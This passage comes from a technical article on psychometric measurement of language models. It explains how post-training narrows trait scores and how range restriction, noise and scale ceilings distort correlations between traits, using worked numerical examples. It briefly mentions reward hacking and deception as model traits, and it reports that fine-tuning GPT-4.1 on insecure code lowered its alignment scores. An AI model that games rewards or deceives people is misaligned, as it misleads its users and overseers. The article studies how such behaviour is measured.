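# Range restriction and variance collapse after post-training as a confound in trait correlations

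## What a correlation between model traits is computed from

To build an assistant, a company first trains a large language model to predict text from a very large collection. The result, called a base model, becomes an assistant through post-training (instruction tuning, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning). Researchers describe how assistants tend to behave with trait scores, which are numbers for dispositions such as honesty or caution, taken from a questionnaire, a behavioural test or a judge's rating. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, which borrows its methods from the measurement of human psychology. Researchers often then correlate the trait scores with one another. When most of the correlations are positive, some infer that one general factor, such as overall good character, explains them.

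A correlation between traits depends on how respondents differ, and post-training tends to make assistants more alike. Psychometricians call it range restriction when a variable has less spread in the group they study than in the group they want to draw conclusions about. Variance collapse here means the loss of spread in trait scores after post-training.

Suppose two research groups score assistants from 1 to 5 for honesty and for caution with harmful requests. In both studies, every assistant scores within 0.2 of 4.7 on both traits, but one group reports a correlation of 0 and the other reports 0.9. Averages this high are ordinary. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, and several behaviours averaged between about 4.6 and 4.8 out of 5.

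### One correlation, worked through

Suppose each group tested five assistants and, to keep things simple, found the same honesty scores.

| Respondent | Honesty (both groups) | Caution, group A | Caution, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

Each column has a mean of 4.7 and contains the same five numbers. Only the pairing differs.

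Covariance measures whether respondents who are above average on one trait are also above average on the other. For each respondent, take the distance from the mean on each trait and multiply the two distances. In group B the products are 0.02, 0.02, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which sum to 0.09. Dividing by one less than the number of respondents gives a covariance of 0.0225. The standard deviation measures the spread of a single trait: square the distances from the mean, add them up (0.10 here), divide by 4 and take the square root, which gives 0.158 for either trait. The correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

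r = cov(X, Y) / (SD(X) × SD(Y)) = 0.0225 / (0.158 × 0.158) = 0.9

In group A the products are −0.02, 0.02, 0, 0.02 and −0.02. They cancel, so r is 0.

Calculating r starts by subtracting the mean from each score, so a high average such as 4.7 implies nothing about r by itself. Shrinking every distance from the mean by the same factor also leaves r unchanged. If each distance fell to a tenth of its size, the covariance and the product of the standard deviations would both fall to a hundredth, and r would stay at 0.9. However, the result would then depend on much smaller differences. Group B's correlation comes entirely from gaps of a tenth or two of a point on a five-point scale, and with five respondents the usual 95% interval around 0.9 runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.99.

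If the scores don't vary at all, the correlation is undefined. If a judge rounded these scores to whole numbers, every score would be 5, both standard deviations would be zero, and r would be zero divided by zero. This happens with real data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which checks what models say about themselves against what they do, drops nine comparisons because the behaviour never occurred in any test condition. For example, three of the model settings never made a forbidden tool call.

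### Choosing the respondents

In a study of people, each row of scores comes from one person. A language model study has no such default, so its designer has to decide what counts as a respondent.

Repeated runs are the easiest data to collect, since a model that samples its words at random answers a little differently each time. They are also the easiest to over-count, because runs of one model are not independent. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 questionnaire items to 25 models 30 times each, which produced 750 complete questionnaires. Contreras weighted the rows so that each model counted once, then repeated the factor analysis on the 25 model averages alone. The two analyses agreed closely.

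A correlation can also be computed across prompt variants. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave 13 small models five personas and also reworded the persona, the instruction, the item and the answer options without changing their meaning. For a substantial share of items, the rewording changed the answers more than switching personas did.

In persona sampling, the researcher gives one model many character descriptions and treats each as a separate respondent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and found the models' answers more coherent and less varied than the employees' own. A respondent can also be a whole model, as in Petrova and Burden's benchmark.

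The meaning of a correlation between honesty and caution depends on what it is computed across. Across runs, a positive correlation means that when a model is more honest than usual, it also tends to be more cautious than usual. Across personas, it means that the model tends to play more honest characters as more cautious, which may reflect only what it has learned about people. Across models, it means that the more honest products on the market also tend to be more cautious. These three correlations can differ. The table below gives invented values for one pair of traits, with the same standard deviation for both.

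| Source of differences | Standard deviation | Correlation | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt variants | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.005 |
| Personas | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.045 |
| Models | 0.4 | +0.8 | +0.128 |
| Everything pooled | 0.52 | +0.33 | +0.088 |

If the four sources are unrelated to each other, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up, and so do their covariances. Pooling all the data therefore gives a correlation of 0.088 / 0.27, or 0.33, which describes none of the four levels. The pooled correlation also depends on how much the models differ. If the standard deviation between them halves to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the pooled correlation drops from 0.33 to −0.05, even though every correlation in the rows above it stays the same.

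Slopes within and between models can also differ widely in real data. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 11 models and estimated separate slopes within models (across prompt and sampling settings) and between them. For self-reported neuroticism and risk-taking in a card game, the slope was −0.05 within models and +0.63 between them, where a positive slope means that more neurotic models take less risk. A stronger stated intention to judge without bias went with more stereotyped answers within a model (−0.63), but the slope between models was close to zero (−0.03). These are standardised slopes linking a self-report to a behaviour, not correlations between two traits, and the +0.63 rests on 11 points, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.05.

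Pooling models can reverse the sign of a correlation, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) gives an example from outside trait research. It relates a measure of how models represent pairs of languages to how well a skill carries over from one language to the other. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.60 within each of three models, but −0.18 when all 396 cases were pooled, because the model with by far the highest average on the measure had the lowest average performance.

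### What a score is made of

Settling the respondents still leaves the score itself, which mixes several things. A simple model splits the score of respondent i on trait j into four terms:

score(i, j) = average(j) + a(j) × G(i) + S(i, j) + E(i, j)

G is the general part, a quantity that varies between respondents and contributes to every trait, with weight a(j). S is the specific part, which is how a respondent differs on this trait and no other. E is measurement noise, such as chance variation in a single sampled answer or an error by the judge. The specific part is worth taking seriously because reward hacking (gaming the measure that training rewards), deception and harmful advice each have their own causes, according to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), which adds that they may also partly reflect common variation.

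If G, S and E are uncorrelated, the variance of a trait score is the sum of their variances. The covariance of two traits comes only from the general part, G, because that is all they share. For example, if honesty and caution each have a variance of 1.0, made up of 0.5 general, 0.3 specific and 0.2 noise, their covariance and correlation are both 0.5.

Reliability is the share of observed variance that is not noise. In this example it is (0.5 + 0.3) / 1.0 = 0.8. Because noise can't be observed directly, researchers estimate reliability by measuring the same respondents twice and correlating the two sets of scores, or from the agreement among the items of one questionnaire. The result depends on the respondents as well as the questionnaire, because the numerator of that fraction is the variance between respondents. Kocielnik and colleagues measured openness twice in separate conversations.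 When the respondents were settings of temperature, random seed and system prompt, the two measurements correlated at 0.01, so nearly all the variation was noise around the model's own mean. When the respondents were personas, the correlation on the same questionnaire was 0.61.

Low reliability lowers the correlation that can be expected between a score and anything else. *Strangers to Themselves* marks six comparisons in which the behaviour did vary but reliability fell below 0.5. Below that level, even a perfect predictor would be expected to correlate with the scores at no more than about 0.7, the square root of 0.5. Even a highly reliable score may not measure what its name suggests. The five traits in Contreras's questionnaire all had reliabilities of 0.93 or more, but the self-reports correlated on average only 0.09 with human ratings of how the same models behaved.

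One score per respondent and trait is not enough to separate the general part, the specific part and noise. Identifying noise requires repeated measurements, and separating general from specific requires several traits. In *Machine individuality* (2026), ten models rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, with repetitions, for 74.9 million ratings in all. This was enough data to separate what the models agreed on, each model's habit of rating high or low, each model's reactions to particular words, and a remainder. The reactions to particular words made up 16.9% of the variance on average.

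### Loadings, components and causes

A factor loading measures how strongly a trait depends on the general part, G. When scores are standardised to a variance of 1, the loading is the correlation between the trait and G. In the example above, each loading is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, and the product of two traits' loadings is their correlation (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5).

Researchers have to infer G from the scores, and many use principal component analysis as a shortcut. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised traits that has the largest possible variance across respondents (the squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would increase the variance without limit). Its size is usually given as a share of the total variance. For k traits that all correlate at r, with r at zero or above, the share is (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. Ten unrelated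 traits give 10%, and ten traits that correlate at 0.5 give 55%. The component is not quite the same as G because it also includes some trait-specific variance and noise, whereas factor analysis is meant to model only what the traits share. Researchers call a dimension a general factor when most traits load on it in the same direction.

The first component's share of the variance is computed only from the correlations and the number of traits, so a large share means only that the correlations are large. A common cause is a stronger claim. It means that changing one thing in the model or its training would change several traits together. If well-funded developers buy one dataset that teaches honesty and a separate one that teaches caution, while poorer developers buy neither, the two traits will correlate strongly across their models and a general factor will appear. Yet retraining one of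 the models on the honesty data alone would leave its caution unchanged. A single internal disposition behind both traits could produce the same correlations. Petrova and Burden, who report a general alignment factor across their 24 models, concede that it could be an artifact of developers training for several objectives in similar ways.

Other general factors have been hard to name. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that the first component explained 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores. It seems to combine a readiness to claim inner experience with socially desirable answering, and they say their analysis cannot show why it arises. In persona samples, a large first component can be a sign of bad data. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that the first component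 explains a median 49% of the variance when generative models answer for 100 real people, against 33% in those people's own answers. This difference probably doesn't mean that the generated answers have a stronger common cause.

The way models use an answer scale can produce the same pattern. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared items worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A person who answers by content agrees with one and disagrees with the other. Average answers to the two kinds of neuroticism item correlated at −0.82 among 20,993 people, but at +0.68 across 56 models. Models that agreed more with the worried items also tended to agree more with the calm ones, which suggests a response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever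 the item says. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between models on the five personality traits to this bias. It affects every item much as G does, and a factor analysis of items all worded in one direction cannot separate the two.

A correlation between two model traits is the covariance from the general part of the scores divided by the spread from the general, specific and noise parts together. Post-training can shrink the variance of these parts by different amounts, and it can push scores against the top of the scale, where the parts no longer simply add up. Which changes in correlation follow from arithmetic alone when the spread changes?

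## How post-training narrows and shifts trait scores

Post-training changes how often a model gives each possible answer to a question, so it most directly affects the spread of scores across repeated runs. Differences between personas or between models can also shrink, or they can grow even when every respondent receives the same training.

### How a reward tilts the answers

Developers often train a model to earn a high reward, usually a score that predicts which answers human raters would prefer, and add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, training then maximises

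average reward − β × KL(new, old)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new answer probabilities are from the old ones. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of moving away. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the known solution, in which y is any possible answer:

new probability(y) = old probability(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

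Z is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. If we call this distribution the target, we can rewrite the objective as β × log Z − β × KL(new, target). Z depends only on the old probabilities and the rewards, so training can improve the objective only by reducing the KL term. That term reaches its minimum, zero, only when the new probabilities equal the target, so no other distribution does better.

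Suppose a base model answers an item such as "I keep my promises" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward rises by 1 with each step up the scale. At β = 0.5, each step multiplies the base model's probability by another factor of e², or about 7.4.

| Answer | Old probability | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 0.004 |
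| 3 | 0.4 | 54.6 | 21.8 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 403 | 80.7 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2,981 | 298.1 | 0.741 |

The mean rises from 3.0 to about 4.7 and the standard deviation falls from 1.10 to 0.59. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting distribution (β = 1), the mean rises only to 4.1 and the standard deviation falls only to 0.93.

The formula is an idealisation. Developers mostly train on ordinary requests, so the reward of 1 per step stands in for whatever a model carries over from them to a questionnaire. Real training may also stop short of the optimum, and some of it has no such penalty. The formula still gives the direction and rough shape of the change.

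### When respondents move closer together

The next example applies the same reward, again at β = 0.5, to two more respondents, which could be models from different developers or personas given to one model.

| Respondent | Starting probabilities of answers 1 to 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.00 → 4.68 | 1.10 → 0.59 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 2.55 → 4.56 | 1.12 → 0.68 |
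| C | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 2.60 → 3.54 | 0.80 → 0.57 |

After post-training, all three respondents vary less from run to run. The gap between A and B shrinks from 0.45 to 0.12, but the gap between A and C grows from 0.40 to 1.14.

Under this kind of tilt, a respondent's mean rises with the reward per step divided by β, at a rate equal to the current variance of its answers. B catches up with A because its answers vary slightly more throughout, while C falls behind because its answers vary less. C also never answers 5, and the tilt multiplies probabilities, so that probability stays at zero. Under an extremely strong reward, A and B would both end at 5 and C would end at 4.

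Developers also train with different rewards and strengths. If two developers both start from respondent A, but one trains at β = 1 and the other at β = 0.5, their models end up 0.59 points apart.

Answers that vary little across runs therefore don't imply that the respondents have become alike, and a study needs to measure the two kinds of spread separately. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures both. Each model answers 30 moral questionnaire items ten times as each of 100 personas. One measure is how much the personas' average answers differ, and the other is how much a single persona's answers to the same item vary.

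### Typicality bias

The reward in the example favours one end of the scale, but models' answers also narrow on questions where no answer is better than another. Zhang and colleagues show that models asked to name a US state tend to repeat California and Texas. Researchers call this concentration on a few typical answers mode collapse.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of it to the human raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. They call this typicality bias and write it as an extra term in the reward:

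reward(y) = true usefulness(y) + α × log(old probability(y)) + noise

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier formula turns the extra term into a power of the old probability:

new probability(y) ∝ old probability(y)^γ × exp(true usefulness(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ affects their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely. When α equals β, γ is 2, and respondent A's probabilities become 0.04, 0.15, 0.62, 0.15 and 0.04. The standard deviation falls to 0.78, but the mean stays at 3.0 because the distribution was symmetrical around 3.

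To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer that a base model found more likely tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. The bias therefore remains after matching on correctness, but the pairs weren't matched on clarity or completeness, and a likelier answer might simply be better written. The estimates also use the average log probability per word fragment, not the log probability of the whole answer, so one can't put them directly into the formula for γ.

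### Where the variety disappears

Typicality bias in ratings can affect a model only in the training stages that use ratings. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and a final stage of reinforcement learning often rewards answers that pass a program's check.

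Zhang and colleagues measured how different a model's poems were from one another at each stage of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints. Diversity was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came before preference training, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain that part. Zhang and colleagues mention overfitting in fine-tuning and rigid chat formats as other causes.

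Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, testing 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think line is trained on the written reasoning of two other models, the Instruct line is trained on a broader mix of sources, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

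| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct go through the same kinds of training and end up with nearly the same diversity, but they lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the data, since two teacher models supply a narrower range of answers than many sources do. Instruct's fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and recovers some of the diversity Think had lost, so the two lines are not fully separate. RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks, since on story writing the model probably kept its variety because it had changed little. It had no reward for creative writing, and a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more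 than 97% for Think and Instruct.

Other studies also found an overall loss of diversity, but their results differ on individual stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested hypotheses fixed in advance and found that diversity fell at each of three stages on two sets of prompts, including the reinforcement learning stage at which Think regained a little. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from a base model, Qwen3-14B, and from the instruct model, the assistant made from it. The ten answers formed 9.3 clusters on average for the base model and 3.6 for the instruct model. All ten fell into a single cluster for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruct model. However, the clusters depend on shared word pairs, so two wordings of the same answer can count as different.

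Fine-tuning can increase variation as well as reduce it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models start out more varied than the data they are meant to match and others less varied, and fine-tuning can move both kinds closer to the data's level of variation.

A narrow set of trait scores under one prompt is weak evidence that the model can't produce others, since changing the request can restore some of the diversity lost in post-training. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers together with their probabilities and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity on the poem task, compared with 24% for an ordinary request. Karouzos and colleagues instead turned off the Think models' reasoning, saw no recovery, and concluded that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem alone. These results are compatible because turning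 off the reasoning leaves the request unchanged, whereas the most typical response to a request for several answers with probabilities is itself varied.

### From varied text to varied trait scores

Text diversity is only a rough guide to the spread of trait scores. On questions about contested values, the Think model's answers lost 78% of their diversity in meaning by the main measure, but they still tended to contradict each other on a separate test for logical conflict. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence. On story prompts, the variety of words rose while the variety of meaning fell. A trait score would usually record only which side an answer takes, and a model can switch sides or keep to one however much its phrasing varies.

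Questionnaire scores also narrow after post-training, though less than the text measures. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of scores on the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) was about 15 to 33% lower in tuned models than in their untuned counterparts. The paper suggests this is because untuned models react more strongly to the wording of a prompt. If so, much of the lost variance is noise rather than differences between respondents.

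*SimBench* (2025) measures how closely models reproduce the distribution of human answers to survey questions. Base models did better on questions where people disagree, and instruct models did better where people agree. This is the pattern to expect if instruct models tend to give narrow distributions whatever the question.

Trait scores still vary a lot after post-training. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, found that scores stayed unstable across model sizes and despite several attempts to steady them. Misaligned personas varied significantly more than the ordinary helpful assistant, which fits the idea that post-training narrows the assistant's answers most.

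### Six base models and their instruct versions

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) has the comparison most directly relevant to trait correlations, because it examines both the spread of scores and the relations between traits in the same models. It compares six small base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with their instruct versions. Every model answered a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation (controlling one's own behaviour to reach a goal). Three system prompts, three temperature settings and three repeats gave 27 outputs per item.

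Scores varied significantly less in the instruct models for all six traits except agreeableness. The size of the drop is uncertain. The introduction reports 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation without naming the measure, while a figure caption reports 60 to 66% for the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median score. Using different measures of spread could produce different percentages, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

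Instruct models were also more open, more agreeable and less neurotic on average. In a logistic regression used to tell instruct models from base models, openness had a coefficient of 1.48. One standard deviation more openness therefore multiplied the odds that a model was an instruct version by about 4.4, with the other traits held constant. Han and colleagues misread this coefficient as a difference in openness of about 1.5 standard deviations.

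Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, also found a general shift towards desirable traits when they compared base and instruct versions within a set of 244 models. The models differed little from one another overall. The evidence on openness is less settled. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, used 8,000 multiple-choice items about concrete situations and found that post-training raised agreeableness and conscientiousness but lowered openness and extraversion. A model may describe itself as open to new experiences and still recommend the conventional choice.

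Han and colleagues predicted self-regulation from the Big Five traits, separately for base and instruct models.

| Trait | Slope, base models | Slope, instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 7.62 | 12.32 |
| Agreeableness | 6.60 | 11.36 |
| Openness | not significant | 15.23 |
| Extraversion | not significant | 23.33 |
| Neuroticism | not significant | −16.27 |

*The Personality Illusion* describes this in its abstract as stronger trait correlations that mirror human data. But these numbers are regression slopes. With a single predictor, the two are related by

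slope = r × SD(self-regulation) / SD(trait)

If a predictor's spread halved and nothing else changed, the slope would double while the correlation stayed the same. This effect doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the steeper slopes here. If self-regulation lost 45% of its spread and the Big Five lost 40%, unchanged correlations would have meant slopes about 8% lower. The two slopes that were already significant instead rose by 62% and 72%, so the correlations probably rose too. This is only a rough check, because the 40% is an average over five traits and the calculation is exact only for one predictor at a time.

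It's harder to say which correlation rose, because the regression mixes differences between models with differences between prompts, temperatures and repeats. Each group has 162 questionnaires, 27 from each of six models, and repeated runs of the same model add less information than independent ones would. If a share ρ of the variance lies between models, the effective number of independent questionnaires is roughly 162 / (1 + 26ρ), which is about 12 when ρ is 0.5 and 6 when ρ is 1. Han and colleagues allowed for repeated measurements in their logistic regression, but they describe this one as an ordinary linear regression.

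Their later experiment gives some reason to doubt a common cause. When they prompted instruct models to play a character with strong self-regulation, self-regulation and conscientiousness scores rose, but agreeableness and openness fell, although both had positive slopes in the earlier analysis. Prompting for an agreeable character had no consistent effect on self-regulation. These estimates hold the other traits fixed, so they don't give the total change in each score. Still, if one disposition were behind all the traits, they should have moved together more clearly. The self-reports also predicted behaviour poorly. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from research on people.

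### Less spread, a ceiling or a constant answer

A lower standard deviation can come from quite different changes to the answers. Respondent A's item can illustrate all of them.

| Outcome | Probabilities of answers 1 to 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| Less spread around the same mean | 0.04, 0.15, 0.62, 0.15, 0.04 | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| Mean near the ceiling | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05, 0.20, 0.74 | 4.7 | 0.59 |
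| One constant answer | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

When the mean stays in the middle, the scale still has room to record differences in both directions. Extraversion in Han and colleagues' data may be an example, since its variability fell sharply without a significant shift in its level. (Models that play personas sometimes crowd towards the midpoint as well.)

The scale limits how much scores can vary when their mean is near the ceiling. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores with mean m cannot have a standard deviation above √((m − 1)(5 − m)). The limit is 2 at a mean of 3, but only 0.62 at 4.9. Some of the drop in variability for a trait such as openness could therefore come from the higher mean. A ceiling also hides differences between models. For example, a model that lies once in a hundred conversations and one that lies once in ten thousand may both score 5.

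Further training can reveal or restore spread in trait scores. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, a judge gave the released GPT-4.1 an average alignment score of 93.3 out of 100, with a standard error of 0.3. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the average was 41.9 and the standard error 2.6. If the number of judgments was similar, the standard deviation of the scores was almost nine times as large after fine-tuning.

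A model that gives the same answer to every item can do so at any point on the scale. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports questionnaire scores for eight post-trained models, averaged over several prompts. Qwen2.5-72B scored 5.00 for conscientiousness and Qwen3-30B scored 5.00 for agreeableness, with no variance among the items of either trait. On a values questionnaire with a six-point scale, Qwen3-30B scored the maximum on five of ten values, including benevolence and hedonism, while Qwen2.5-7B scored the minimum of 1.00 for power. Some models scored below the ceiling, such as the two GPT-OSS models, which averaged 3.67 and 3.94 for agreeableness.

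A model's average scores can also have zero variance across items while its answers vary across prompts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged exactly 1.50 on every hedonism item. If each answer was a whole number, the model must have answered each item differently under different prompts.

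## How reduced spread lowers correlations

A narrow set of scores can have exactly the same correlations as a wide one, because r doesn't change when all of a trait's scores move closer to their mean by the same factor, and that factor can differ between traits. If post-training halves every distance from the mean for honesty and cuts every distance for caution to a tenth, the covariance and the product of the two standard deviations both fall to a twentieth of their original values, so r is unchanged.

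This holds only if all parts of a score shrink together, including the noise. In the earlier example, honesty and caution each had a variance of 1.0 (0.5 general, 0.3 specific and 0.2 noise) and correlated at 0.5. If only the standard deviation of the general part halves, its variance falls to 0.125, each trait's total variance falls to 0.625, and the correlation falls to 0.125 / 0.625, or 0.2. The correlation falls when the covariance of two traits shrinks by a larger proportion than their variances.

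A lower correlation after post-training sometimes reflects a real change, for example if training makes models more alike in whatever the traits have in common. But it can also come from the choice of respondents, noise in the scores or the limits of the scale.

### Selecting on one trait

Suppose a researcher wants to know how honesty and caution are related across all models, but has data only for models above some minimum honesty score. This is direct range restriction. If both traits have a standard deviation of 1 in the full group and correlate at R, the best straight line for predicting caution is

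caution = R × honesty + remainder

where the remainder has a variance of 1 − R². Dropping the less honest models reduces the standard deviation of honesty to some fraction u. It doesn't change the slope of the line or the scatter around it, provided that the relationship really is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere. Among the models that are left, the covariance is therefore R × u² and the variance of caution is R²u² + 1 − R². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

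r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

With R = 0.6 and u = 0.5, r is 0.3 / √0.73, or about 0.35. *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) traces the reverse formula, which estimates R from r, to work by Karl Pearson in 1903. The next table gives r for other starting values.

| Correlation in the full group (R) | u = 0.8 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
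| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Weak correlations shrink almost in proportion to u, but strong ones shrink less because the remainder, which selection does not change, makes up a smaller share of caution's variance.

*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses real data in which scores on two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlated at 0.66. Among people with an SAT score above 1200, the standard deviation of the SAT was 51% of its original size and the correlation was 0.43. The formula predicts 0.41. Also requiring an ACT score above 29 lowered the correlation to 0.25. Selection can also raise r, because keeping only people at the two ends of a distribution makes u larger than 1.

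Post-training changes scores without removing any models, so this formula needs an extra assumption. Suppose training halves the spread of honesty across models. If caution scores don't change, training has only rescaled honesty, and r remains 0.6. If caution shifts with honesty along the original regression line and the residual variance stays the same, r falls to 0.35. Which of these happens depends on what causes caution, which we can't infer from the original correlation. The formula fits better when models are removed, as when a leaderboard lists only those above a minimum honesty score.

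### Noise that doesn't shrink

Measurement noise adds to the standard deviations but not to the covariance, as long as the noise in one trait is unrelated to the noise in the other. The correlation a study observes is then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

where the true correlation is the one that noise-free scores would show. If that is 0.6 and both traits have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.48. If post-training then halves the true standard deviations and leaves the noise alone, reliability falls to 0.5 and the observed correlation to 0.30. The table compares this with other things that could happen to the noise. The true correlation is 0.6 wherever true differences remain.

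| What changes | True variance | Noise variance | Observed SD | Reliability | Observed r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| True SD halves, noise stays | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| True SD halves, and so does the SD of one of two equal noise sources | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| True SD halves, and so does all the noise | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
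| True differences vanish, noise stays | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The drop in observed standard deviation (SD) poorly predicts the drop in correlation. The correlation is unchanged in one row where the observed SD is 0.50, but much lower in another where the SD is 0.63. In the last row, the scores keep 45% of their original spread even though the models no longer differ at all.

*Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) describes the same problem in job testing. Employers hire people for many reasons, and psychologists often test them only afterwards. Hiring narrows the range of true ability among the people tested, but it can't narrow the range of errors in a test the employer didn't use. In 425 studies of an American aptitude test, the standard deviation among workers averaged 67% of its value among applicants.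 The test's reliability among applicants was 0.81, so the standard deviation of true ability must have fallen further, to √((0.67² − 0.19) / 0.81), or 56%.

Whether noise stays constant after post-training depends on its source. In a study that compares models, run-to-run variation in a model's answers is noise, and post-training usually reduces it. Errors by the judge that scores the answers have no obvious reason to shrink, and may grow if the judge has to separate answers that are nearly all good. Reduced spread is therefore more likely to lower correlations in a benchmark that averages many runs but relies on one judge than in a questionnaire that needs no judge. It would be a mistake to assume constant noise, because in the base and instruct models that Han and colleagues compared, scores narrowed while the relations between traits probably became stronger.

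Noise can account for most of the variance in scores even without post-training if the respondents hardly differ. Openness had a reliability of 0.01 across Kocielnik and colleagues' prompt and sampling settings. At that reliability, its expected correlation with a perfectly related trait whose reliability is 0.8 would be only √(0.01 × 0.8), or about 0.09.

In another part of their study, Kocielnik and colleagues compared how well two kinds of self-report, a Big Five questionnaire and questions about attitudes and intentions towards a specific behaviour, predicted behaviour when models played personas. The ranking of models on the second kind was highly consistent across conditions, with an agreement coefficient of at least 0.85 in all 16 combinations of task and question type. A loss of variance in those scores therefore couldn't explain why the two kinds of self-report differed in how well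 they predicted behaviour.

### Ceilings

Unlike selection, a ceiling keeps every respondent in the sample, but it records any score above the scale's maximum as the maximum. Suppose honesty and caution follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and correlate at 0.6, and are measured on a scale with such a ceiling.

| Share of respondents at the maximum | SD after the ceiling | r, ceiling on one trait | r, ceiling on both |
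|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
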